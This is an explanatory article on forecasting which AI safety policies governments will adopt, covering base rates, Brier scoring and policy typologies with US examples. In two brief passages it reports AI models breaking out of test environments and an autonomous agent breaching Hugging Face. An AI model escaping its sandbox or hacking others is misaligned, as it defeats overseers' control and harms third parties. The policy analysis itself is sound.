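# Forecasting Which AI Safety Policies Governments Will Adopt

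## What does it mean to forecast the adoption of an AI safety policy?

Forecasting the adoption of an AI safety policy means estimating how likely a government is to put a given measure into legal or official effect by a given date. An AI safety policy here is a government measure meant to reduce the risk of human extinction or comparable catastrophe from advanced AI. This excludes much other AI legislation, such as bills on data centres' electricity use or on retraining workers. The work is closer to election forecasting than to engineering. Someone can be good at it without a firm view on how dangerous AI is, but they need to know what the measures are and how a proposal becomes law.

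The danger is that companies will build AI systems that surpass people at most tasks and that nobody can control. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, traces the risk to "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, and exempts most practical AI research, such as work on cancer detection. In 2023 leading AI researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show concern but not how large the risk is. That year Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. In an older survey, which Perry and Uuk (2019) cite in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI at 5%.

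Miotti argues for government rules over voluntary commitments, under which each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, nobody enforces the promises, and auditors have to show that a system is dangerous when the developer ought to show that it is safe. Members of Congress now make a similar case. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself," and pointed to AI models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Perry and Uuk, however, cite one legal scholar who thinks existing tort law already gives large companies some reason for care, at least with narrow AI, and others who think pre-emptive bans and regulation tend to hurt a field in the long run.

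### From research grants to a ban

The available measures range from light to heavy, roughly by how much they restrict frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American politicians proposed examples of most of these measures in 2026, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, covers many of them. The American examples here were all still proposals when their sources described them in November and early December.

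- Research funding pays people to work on making AI systems safe. Developers need do nothing.
- A government testing institute gives officials the staff and methods to examine models. Senator Mark Warner's framework would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, lead a process for testing and verifying them.
- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell the government when something goes wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell's list of reportable events includes loss of control over autonomous agents and the failure of critical safeguards.
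- Independent audits bring in outsiders to check a developer's safety work. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, combines them with incident reporting.
- Licences make permission a condition of release or of doing business at all. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further: according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter.
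- Liability makes developers or operators pay for harm after the fact. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.
- Limits on training cap what developers may build. Miotti wants a worldwide ceiling of 10^24 floating point operations (a count of the arithmetic that goes into training a model), which he puts at around the size of ChatGPT.
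- A ban forbids some kind of system outright. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard the public.

This order is approximate. Liability forbids nothing in advance, but the prospect of ruinous damages could stop a company that a lenient licensing office would have approved. Bills also bundle several measures. The House's draft SAFE AI Act, the subject of Jacobs' statement, contains incident reporting, government evaluators inside the companies, a liability regime, emergency powers to halt a model, and a power to enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow. That bill and incident reporting therefore need separate forecasts. Congress could pass the bill's lighter measures without the heavier ones, or pass a reporting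 duty in another bill, so the chance of *some* federal reporting duty is at least as high as the chance of any single bill that contains one.

### Adoption and the stages around it

Political scientists often divide policymaking into five stages, a scheme that Knill and Tosun, in *Policy-making*, trace to Harold Lasswell's work of 1956. First a problem gets onto the agenda, meaning that officials give it attention. Then people formulate proposals, and a government adopts one of them. Agencies implement it, and finally someone evaluates the results, which may put the problem back on the agenda. Knill and Tosun warn that this is a simplification, since many actors may work on several stages at once. Perry and Uuk cite the political scientist Paul Sabatier's harsher criticism that the scheme contains no theory of what causes a policy to move from one stage to the next. A forecaster can therefore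 use the stages to describe where a measure stands, but needs other evidence to estimate its chances of advancing.

They do help in reading the news, though. AI was on the American agenda in November 2026, when 56% of voters in one exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The SAFE AI Act was in formulation. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, asked for comments, and released a discussion draft by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was a step further along. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it on 23 July and that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

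A measure is adopted when it takes legal or official effect. For a federal statute, that is ordinarily the day the bill becomes law, and for an executive order, the day the president signs it. A press conference or a vote in one chamber does not count. Implementation can come much later. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not apply for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is moving.

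Whether a government will adopt a measure is a separate question from whether it should. Someone can think a ban on superintelligence is the right policy and still give it a 1% chance of passing next year.

Adoption also doesn't settle whether a measure will work. Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, for example, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not cover the event that prompted it. Perry and Uuk distinguish between outputs, which are the things a government does or produces (such as a shutdown rule), and outcomes, which are what happens to society as a result (such as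 fewer catastrophes).

Whether an adopted policy will last is a separate question. Hayes (2014) says in *The Public Policy Cycle* that governments rarely terminate a policy outright after evaluating it. Executive orders are more fragile than this suggests, because a new president can revoke a predecessor's.

The probabilities for these questions can be multiplied together. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an audit law a 30% chance of adoption, a 70% chance that the agency enforces it if adopted, and a 50% chance that enforced audits noticeably lower the risk. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 10%. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-Bench*, a test of how well AI models predict the fate and effects of policies, object that forecasting only whether a policy will pass leaves out whom it affects, how they respond and whether it helps or harms them. They are right,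 but forecasting passage has one large advantage because there is usually a public record of whether it happened.

### How wording changes the answer

When a forecasting question about policy adoption is flawed, it is usually because people can still disagree about what counts as adoption. For example, the hypothetical question "Will the United States require safety testing of frontier AI models before release?" is ambiguous in at least four ways, though it sounds clear.

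In this question, "the United States" could mean the federal government or any state. The question also has no deadline, which matters because the new Congress would have only a few weeks to act by January 2027 but nearly its full two-year term by December 2028. The word "require" is ambiguous too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework through which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also ruled out reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Forecasters who count voluntary testing would say the answer was already close to yes, while those who want a binding duty would look to a bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced on 10 November,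 which would require developers to submit models to the National Security Agency for review. The distinction between voluntary and binding is less clear in practice. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The last detail left unspecified is which legal instrument counts as adoption. If an executive order is enough, the president can settle the question alone. A statute normally needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, and from January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House.

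Even if a forecasting question names a particular bill, the title may not reliably identify the policy. In late 2026, Warner's proposal and the House draft were both called the SAFE AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from placing certain new duties on AI developers, but its Democratic sponsor's rewrite, under the same title, would displace only the weaker state laws. A bill's text can also be added to another bill. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to attach text from several chip export bills to the annual defence authorisation act. If that succeeds, "Will the Chip Security Act become law?" could resolve as no even though the substance of the bill becomes law.

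A usable version of the invented question might run:

> Will a US federal statute become law in 2027 that requires at least one private developer to submit an AI model for safety testing, by the government or an independent body, before public release? Executive orders, state laws and voluntary agreements do not count. The requirement can be in any bill, and the statute counts from the day it becomes law, even if the requirement takes effect later.

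The wording is clumsy, but two strangers reading it in January 2028 would probably agree on the answer. They could still disagree about Gottheimer's bill, which lets a developer release its model if the government misses its review deadline. A strict reader might deny that the bill requires testing before release, but it counts under the wording above because the duty is to submit the model.

A bill's success is known as soon as it passes, but a bill that has not passed remains pending until its legislature adjourns, which can take up to two years. Le and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for recent measures whose outcomes their AI model could not have seen in training. They found only three clear failures, and set aside 68 predictions on pending measures to score after the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Anyone who tallies results early will count the successes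 but miss most of the failures, and so overestimate how often measures pass. A fixed closing date, as in the question above, avoids this.

### Probabilities and how to score them

A probability forecast assigns each question a number between 0 and 1. A forecaster who gives a measure a 0.7 chance of adoption also allows a 30% chance that it fails, so its failure does not prove them wrong. One can check their forecasts as a group, since about seven in ten of the measures they gave 0.7 should have been adopted.

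The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, turns such a batch into one number. Code each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between forecast and outcome, square it, and average the squares. Zero is perfect, and 1 is what you get for being certain and wrong every time. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
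|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research funding | 0.9 | Adopted (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Audit duty | 0.4 | Not adopted (0) | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| Licensing regime | 0.2 | Adopted (1) | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |

The squares add up to 0.81, so the forecaster's average score is 0.27. The forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions but still did slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 0.5 to everything. Most of the error comes from the licensing regime. If that had failed too, the score would have been 0.07. Three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster's skill.

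Squaring the gap also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes a bill has a 30% chance of passing but is tempted to announce 10% because it sounds more decisive. Given that belief, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25 for announcing 10% and 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for announcing 30%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster can expect to do better by announcing 30%. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² is smallest when q equals p.

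When an event is rare, however, a forecaster can get a low score without any skill. If 2 bills in 100 pass, someone who forecasts 0% for every bill scores 0.02, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of politics. It is fairer to compare the forecaster with someone who gives every bill the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. Forecasting a base rate of 2% for every bill scores 0.0196 here, and a forecaster who can't get a lower score has added no useful information to the base rate.

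### Who wants the number

Forecasts are most obviously useful to advocates. Perry and Uuk stress that openings for new policy come rarely and close quickly. In December 2026, an organisation with the staff for only one campaign might have had to choose between the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, and would have wanted to know each bill's chances of adoption as well as its merits.

Forecasts give officials time to prepare. A department with ninety days to write shutdown rules for frontier AI has little time if it starts hiring only once the bill is law. Researchers can also use forecasts to test theories of politics, since predicting an event on the record is a much harder test than explaining it afterwards.

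Companies forecast adoption largely to decide what to prepare for. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, advises firms that operate in many states to watch Anthropic's draft closely, because it would override some state AI laws, and to raise testing and incident reporting with their AI suppliers now. Preparing can be worthwhile for such a company even if the bill is unlikely to pass. If preparing early costs $1 million and preparing late would cost $10 million, early preparation is worth it when the bill has more than a 10% chance of passing.

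## How often do AI safety measures become law?

Congress passes few AI bills, and none that it has passed so far is a binding AI safety policy. Le and colleagues counted 82,967 bills in the 114th to 119th Congresses, starting in January 2015. Of these, 558 were related to AI, and 14 of those (2.5%) became law. The count is provisional until the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

Federal AI statutes from these years impose few requirements on the companies that build the models. A 2020 law supports research on detecting computer-generated media, and a 2022 law sets up AI training for federal procurement staff. According to the law firm Buchanan, the current Congress had passed only one AI bill by the summer of 2026, which makes it a crime to share "revenge porn", including AI-generated fakes. None of these laws requires frontier developers to test, audit or report on their models because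 of catastrophic risk.

### The states pass more

State legislatures enact AI bills at several times the federal rate. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, or 12%. In 2024, states enacted 99 of 634, or 16%. The number of new laws rose by almost half, but the share of bills enacted fell. Neither rate is unusual for state bills, since MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) puts the average across all subjects at under 15%.

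Most of the 144 laws don't address catastrophic risk. Deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) account for 67. Another 27 contain no mandates, and 22 cover only the government's own use of AI. The remaining 28 impose specific duties on private developers or users of AI, and most of these are narrow, such as rules for therapy chatbots. Two of the 28 are frontier safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to write and share safety reports.

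The figures for 2026 are still incomplete. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 AI-related bills in 45 states. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, slightly behind the previous year's pace. Dividing the laws by the bills gives 7%, but that is too low for the full year because California's governor acts on most bills in September. Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) counts only 84 laws for almost the same period, even though it includes bills that had passed but not yet become law. It also reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in adopting a frontier safety framework, and is the first state to require independent audits.

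### What a bill count leaves out

Counting bills can understate how often policies become law, because members of Congress often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. The MATCH Act on chip exports, for example, has one number in the House and another in the Senate. Normally only one of the two bills can become law, so the other counts as a failure even if the policy succeeds. If all 558 federal bills came in such pairs, they would amount to 279 proposals, and 14 laws would be a success rate of 5%. Duplicates also lower the state success rate, because MultiState counts New York's companion bills separately when legislators introduce them but combines them once they become law.

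Congress also passes policies inside other bills. The National AI Initiative Act, which set up a federal programme for AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The chip export provisions proposed for the next defence act come from at least four bills, according to Lau and colleagues. If those provisions pass, a researcher counting bills could record four failures and one defence act, and might not even classify that act as an AI law.

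Some sponsors don't expect their bills to pass. In Arizona, Democratic governor Katie Hobbs accuses Republican legislators of trying to make her look obstructionist by sending her bills they know she will veto. Arizona Capitol Times' *All the bills Gov. Katie Hobbs vetoed since taking office in 2023* (2026) reports that 50 of her 390 vetoes were of bills she had already vetoed in an earlier session. Another 30 vetoed bills were due to be reintroduced in 2026, most of them barely changed. A forecaster who counts each reintroduced bill as a new attempt will underestimate the chances of a bill whose sponsors are trying to pass it.

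For these reasons, the raw rate understates a serious proposal's chances of becoming law, but counting enactments can also overstate how much of a policy was adopted. The broad AI governance law that Texas enacted in 2025 counts as a success, even though legislators had already removed many of the duties on private companies that had drawn attention to the bill.

A bigger difficulty here is that "AI-related" is a broad label. MultiState includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items that encourage AI investment. CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado's AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills but only 38 in which AI is the main subject. Thirteen of those 38, about a third, are now law.

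The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) also used a narrower definition, and found just 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It classified 2.9% of them (about six) as frontier or foundation model bills and 5.4% (about 11 more) as AI safety bills. Two frontier safety bills from that year became law, a success rate of around 30% counting only the frontier category and a little over 10% counting both. Neither figure is much use alone, because reclassifying a few bills can change the rate substantially. They do suggest that state frontier safety bills weren't obviously doing worse than other AI bills.

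### How the odds change along the way

A bill's chances of becoming law improve as it advances. In an invented example, 1,000 bills are introduced in Congress, 100 get out of committee, 60 pass one chamber and 25 become law. A new bill then has a 2.5% chance of becoming law, compared with 25% for a bill that has left committee and 42% for one that has passed a chamber. The chances rise partly because the bill has cleared an obstacle, and partly because leaders tend to spend time on bills they already expect to pass. A bill that clears one stage can still stall at the next. By the summer of 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved bipartisan bills on data centres and children's online safety, but Buchanan noted that none had advanced in the Senate.

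In CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026), the law professor Chris Micheli says that 63% of the bills introduced in California for the 2026 session reached Governor Gavin Newsom, compared with an average of about 45% over the thirty years Micheli has kept track. Newsom signed 1,040 bills and vetoed 120, according to KALW's *Newsom signs more than 1,000 bills as he ends his final term* (2026), so he signed 90% of those that reached him. An introduced bill therefore had a 57% chance of becoming law (0.63 × 0.90), which is far above the average for state bills.

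Over Newsom's eight years, about 7,800 bills reached him and he vetoed just over 1,000, or 13%. Jefferson Public Radio's *Gavin Newsom is vetoing 1 of every 5 bills. Here's why* (2024) reports veto rates of less than 8% in 2021, 15% in 2023, and 18% for the bills he had acted on by late September 2024. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but last did so in 1979.

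But the average veto rate may not apply to frontier safety bills. Newsom's most common objection in 2024 was cost to the state budget, which he cited in about 40% of his vetoes. A safety bill puts most of its costs on companies, so that objection matters less, while lobbying and politics probably matter more. Micheli thinks politics decides only a small number of bills, but frontier AI bills are likely to be among them. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier safety bill.

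Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, a year later. Bills on chatbots for children followed a similar pattern. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists Newsom's veto of AB 1064, which would have restricted these chatbots. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as adding protections for minors who use them. A governor who vetoes a bill may therefore sign some version of the policy later, so the forecast depends heavily on the deadline.

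Veto rates also depend on who controls the legislature. In Virginia, the Republican governor Glenn Youngkin issued 41 vetoes in the two years when each party held one chamber and 397 in the two years when Democrats held both, according to *Spanberger sure did veto a lot of Democratic bills her freshman year* (Graham, 2026). California's 13% veto rate comes from a Democratic governor and a Democratic legislature, so it would be a bad guide to Washington in 2027, when a Democratic Congress will send bills to a Republican president.

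### One bill, three base rates

To use a base rate, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases comparable to the one at hand. Any bill belongs to many such sets, and their base rates differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which John Venn discussed as early as 1866.

Take an invented bill, introduced in California in January 2027, that would make frontier developers carry insurance against catastrophic harm. What is the chance that it becomes law in that session? Here are three classes it belongs to:

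| Reference class | Record | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| State bills affecting private companies' AI, 2025 | 20 of 210 signed or awaiting the governor | 10% |
| California bills on any subject | 45% reach the governor, who signs 87% | 39% |
| Wiener's frontier safety bills, 2024 and 2025 | 1 of 2 signed | 50% |

The highest of the three estimates is five times the lowest, although the arithmetic behind each is correct. If a member of Congress introduced the same text, the federal rate would give a fourth estimate of 2.5%.

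Each class has a different flaw. The first mixes states that pass AI bills at very different rates. *More Than 1000 AI Bills Later*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that across the five most common AI topics, Texas enacted more than a quarter of its 41 bills, while New York passed relatively few of its 76. The second class is large and local, but it is full of routine bills that hardly anyone opposes. It also reflects Newsom's decisions, and he leaves office in January. The third looks closest to the new bill, but it contains only two cases, which people remember because they reached the governor. It omits frontier bills that died quietly in committee.

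Narrowing the class makes the cases more alike but leaves fewer of them, so at some point it stops helping. One way to choose which features should define the class is to see which have mattered before. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022. He and his co-authors found that states were more likely to adopt AI policy when Democrats controlled the whole government, and less likely when inflation or unemployment rose. He warns that the study is already dated. Still, the finding about Democratic control is a reason to put a Californian insurance bill above the national rate, though the opposition it would face is a reason to put it below the rate for ordinary Californian bills. About 20% seems defensible as a starting point, but another careful forecaster could start at 30%.

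### Measures that have never passed

No federal law binds frontier developers on safety, which makes the base rate for such laws harder to estimate. A base rate of 0% would mean that such a law is impossible, and six Congresses' failure to pass one can't show that.

The usual patch is Laplace's rule of succession, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at

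(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming, before seeing any evidence, that every underlying success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, each p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

If the 119th Congress ends without passing a binding frontier safety law, there will have been six Congresses since 2015 and no successes, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the 120th Congress a 1 in 8 chance (12.5%) of passing one. This estimate depends on the starting year, which the rule doesn't specify. Counting only the two Congresses that have begun since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 gives 1 in 4. Counting from the First Congress, in 1789, gives 1 in 121, though that starting point is unreasonable because nobody could have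 proposed such a law then.

A forecaster could also treat each bill as a trial. After 558 AI-related bills with no successes of this kind, the next bill has a 1 in 560 chance of succeeding. If the new Congress introduces 300 more, the same assumptions put the chance that at least one succeeds at 300/(558 + 300 + 1), or 35%. This calculation treats the bills as independent, with the same chance of success. In practice their outcomes are linked, because a hostile committee chair or president can stop all 300, and a bad accident could help many of them at once.

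Laplace's rule also starts far too high for legislation. With no trials, it gives 50%, even for a measure that nobody has ever proposed. A better version takes its imaginary cases from a wider class. The federal rate of 2.5% is 1 success in 40, so a forecaster could add 40 imaginary bills, one of them successful, to the real record. If Congress had rejected 20 frontier safety bills (an invented number), Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/22 chance, or 4.5%, while the adjusted version would give 1/60, or 1.7%. The reference class problem remains, because the forecaster has to choose the wider class and decide how much weight to give it, such as 40 cases or 400.

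Both versions also leave out what a measure would do. Congress has never required frontier developers to report safety incidents or banned superintelligence. Given the same number of failed attempts, the formula gives both measures the same chance, even though a reporting duty would add some paperwork for developers and a ban would end their main line of research.

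## What does the type of a policy suggest about its chances?

If measures of the same type tend to meet similar resistance, a forecaster can use a measure's type to adjust its base rate. The best-known way of sorting policies comes from the American political scientist Theodore Lowi, who proposed three types in a 1964 review article, *American Business, Public Policy, Case-Studies, and Political Theory*. In *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice* (1972), he added a fourth and summed up the idea as "policies determine politics". Lowi thought the content of a proposal largely determines who fights over it and how, whereas the more usual assumption is that the fight between politicians and interest groups determines the policy. If he is right, a forecaster can learn something about a bill's chances just by reading it.

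### Lowi's four types

Lowi starts from the fact that governments coerce people, and asks two questions about how a policy does it.

Two questions can be used to classify policies. The first is whether the coercion is immediate or remote. A penalty for fraudulent advertising is immediate. A subsidy is remote, because the recipient is only offered money and the coercion happens when the government collects taxes. The second is whether the policy acts on individual conduct or on the environment in which people act. The advertising law applies only to advertisers who may have lied. A change in the rate at which the US central bank lends to other banks can alter how much someone invests, even if no official knows that person exists.

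The two questions produce four types:

| | Acts on individual conduct | Acts on the environment of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercion is remote** | Distributive: land grants, tariffs, subsidies | Constituent: new agencies, redrawn electoral districts |
| **Coercion is immediate** | Regulatory: rules against substandard goods and unfair competition | Redistributive: progressive income tax, social security |

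Each type should produce its own kind of conflict. With distributive policy, members of Congress each want something for their own district and support each other's requests (logrolling). Committees settle the details, and the president has little influence. With regulatory policy, trade associations bargain in coalitions that shift from issue to issue, and Congress rewrites the bill in open debate.

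Redistributive policy brings in the umbrella organisations that represent business or labour as a whole, and they form stable, ideological camps. The president usually leads, and Lowi considers such a bill "probably doomed" if the executive stays out. Constituent policy depends mostly on the parties. Lowi's example is Franklin Roosevelt's bill to cut government salaries and veterans' compensation, on which only strenuous party discipline kept rebellious Democrats in line.

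Lowi tested the scheme on 17 published case studies of American policymaking. Four were distributive, six regulatory and seven redistributive, and the participants mostly behaved as he predicted. None was constituent, so there is much less evidence for his claims about that type. He also counted amendments to 62 bills. Over the sponsor's objections, the House added at least two significant amendments to 67% of the regulatory bills and to none of the distributive bills.

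This is decent evidence about how Congress alters bills, but almost no evidence about how often it passes them. Lowi marks only one of his 17 cases, a bill on federal aid to education, as having failed. Most proposals in Congress fail, so his cases can't be a fair sample.

A bill requiring independent audits could become law after Congress amends it to require only a company's own report. Someone forecasting a regulatory measure therefore needs two estimates, one of the chance that the bill becomes law and a lower one of the chance that it does so with its main duty intact. For a research grant, the two should be closer together.

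### Wilson's scheme: who pays and who gains

James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, agreed that the substance of a policy shapes its politics but found Lowi's categories hard to tell apart. As Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, explains, Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small, identifiable group or are spread across a large one. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's 1980 book on regulatory agencies, lists the names Wilson gave to the four combinations:

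- **Client politics** has concentrated benefits and widely spread costs. Sugar subsidies are a standard example, because a few growers gain a lot and each shopper pays slightly more without noticing.
- **Entrepreneurial politics** has concentrated costs and widely spread benefits. The few who would pay have good reason to fight, so the measure needs a politician or campaigner (the "entrepreneur") who can get the public to care.
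- **Interest-group politics** has concentrated costs and concentrated benefits, as when unions and employers fight over workplace safety rules.
- **Majoritarian politics** spreads both widely. The creation of Social Security in 1935 came close to this.

Entrepreneurial measures do sometimes pass. Wilson pointed to the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which Congress adopted over the objections of well-organised businesses. According to Gustavsson, the sponsors of such bills tend to focus publicity on an "evil", preferably one they can link to a named company. They also have little reason to compromise, because compromise would weaken the moral appeal that wins the bill support. Supporters of a client measure, by contrast, do better when it gets no publicity.

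Wilson also separated new policies from amendments to existing ones. A new policy usually requires people to change their minds about what government should do, often after a dramatic event or under an unusually capable leader. Once the government has the new power, people soon stop arguing about whether it should have it. The first federal law requiring audits of frontier developers would probably be harder to pass than a later bill that made the audits stricter.

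Neither Lowi nor Wilson gives probabilities, but *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter by Charles Cameron, ranks Wilson's four types of politics by a policy's chances. Cameron changes Wilson's question slightly, asking whether each side is organised, because political fights can themselves change who gains and who loses. Client politics has the best odds, followed by interest-group politics, with the other two far behind. He isn't sure which of those two is lower, and he says the ranking rests on observation and common sense, not data. He also puts the chances of even client measures far below 100%, because a bill can die at many stages.

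So the schemes can suggest that one measure is more likely to be adopted than another, but not whether the chances are 2% and 4% or 2% and 40%.

### Ten AI safety measures, classified

In 2019, Perry and Uuk used Lowi's types to compare two policies proposed partly to reduce existential risk: AI safety standards and a basic income for workers displaced by AI. Safety standards are regulatory, so Perry and Uuk expected a fight confined largely to regulators, experts and business, with little public attention. A basic income is redistributive and would move a lot of wealth between classes, so they expected a national controversy between those who would gain and those who would lose.

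The expectation about standards was reasonable in 2019 but looks less so now that AI has become an election issue, because a fight over AI rules may not stay among experts.

Perry and Uuk suggested that further work on these types might help people estimate which policies governments will adopt. They also thought the order in which advocates pursue policies matters. Advocates might start with measures that require little political capital, or that make later ones easier, such as an advisory body.

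The table below applies both schemes to ten measures. The entries are judgements, and the last column reflects both a measure's type and how much it would burden its opponents.

| Measure | Lowi's type | Wilson's type | Likely friends | Likely enemies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research grants | Distributive | Client | Universities, safety researchers | Budget cutters | Low |
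| Public computing for researchers | Distributive | Client | Universities, chip and cloud companies | Budget cutters | Low |
| Government testing institute | Constituent | Majoritarian | Technical officials, safety researchers | Opponents of new agencies | Low to medium |
| Incident reporting | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial | Safety groups, security officials | Some frontier developers | Medium |
| Independent audits | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial | Safety groups, audit firms | Most frontier developers | Medium to high |
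| Liability for harm | Regulatory | Interest-group | Trial lawyers, victims' groups | Developers, business associations | High |
| Licences | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial | Safety groups, perhaps a few large developers | Smaller developers, investors | High |
| Limits on training | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial | Safety groups | Frontier developers, chipmakers | Very high |
| Ban on superintelligence | Regulatory | Entrepreneurial | Safety groups, some religious and labour groups | Frontier developers, investors, defence officials | Very high |
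| Basic income | Redistributive | Majoritarian | People who expect to gain, anti-poverty groups | Taxpayers who expect to lose | Very high |

Some policies could change type depending on their details. If audit firms saw a large new market and lobbied for it, audits would move from entrepreneurial to interest-group politics, which would improve their chances according to Cameron's ranking. Licences could move to client politics if the largest developers supported them to keep out competitors. Basic income would become entrepreneurial if a tax on AI companies paid for it.

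Lowi's scheme puts six of the ten measures in a single category, and Wilson's puts five in one. Both schemes distinguish a research grant from a ban on superintelligence, but both put incident reporting in the same category as the ban. To rank measures within the regulatory group, a forecaster has to look at how much each would cost the companies and how hard they would fight it.

### Why grants and new offices should pass more easily

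The schemes are most useful for comparing measures that spend money or set up offices with measures that impose duties. The argument that the former should pass more easily goes roughly like this:

1. Many people have the power to stop a bill, and they mostly use it when they, or groups they listen to, expect to lose from it.
2. A group fights harder over a large loss to its own members than over a small loss that it shares with everyone.
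3. Grants and small offices spread their costs over all taxpayers, while a duty on frontier developers puts most of its costs on a few companies.
4. Grants have identifiable recipients, who will lobby for them.
5. A sponsor can also divide up a grant programme to win votes, for instance by adding a research centre in a doubtful senator's state.
6. Distributive measures therefore have weaker opponents and better-organised supporters than regulatory ones, and constituent measures at least have weaker opponents.

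The difference in step 3 can be large even if two measures cost the same overall. Suppose a grant programme costs $100 million a year. That is about 30 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans, which is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist. An audit duty that costs five developers $20 million a year each has the same total cost, but each developer could spend $1 million on opposing the bill and save far more than that if it failed.

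The argument is weaker for testing institutes than for grants. An institute has few opponents but also few people who would gain much from it, so step 4 hardly applies. Cameron gives the example of asteroid defence. No group really opposes plans to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, but no well-organised group pushes for them either, so little happens. His ranking would give a testing institute poor odds, while steps 1 to 3 suggest fairly good ones.

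Step 3 also assumes that a new office will stay harmless to companies. Companies may oppose even a small institute if they think Congress will later give it the power to block their products. Any argument of this kind also faces the difficulty, which DeLong mentions, that often nobody knows in advance how a measure's costs and benefits will be distributed.

### The record on money

The largest distributive measure connected with AI is the American chip subsidy programme. Congress authorised it in January 2021, in the same defence act that contained the National AI Initiative Act, but did not fund it until August 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act then set aside about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives for manufacturers. The Senate passed that act 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour.

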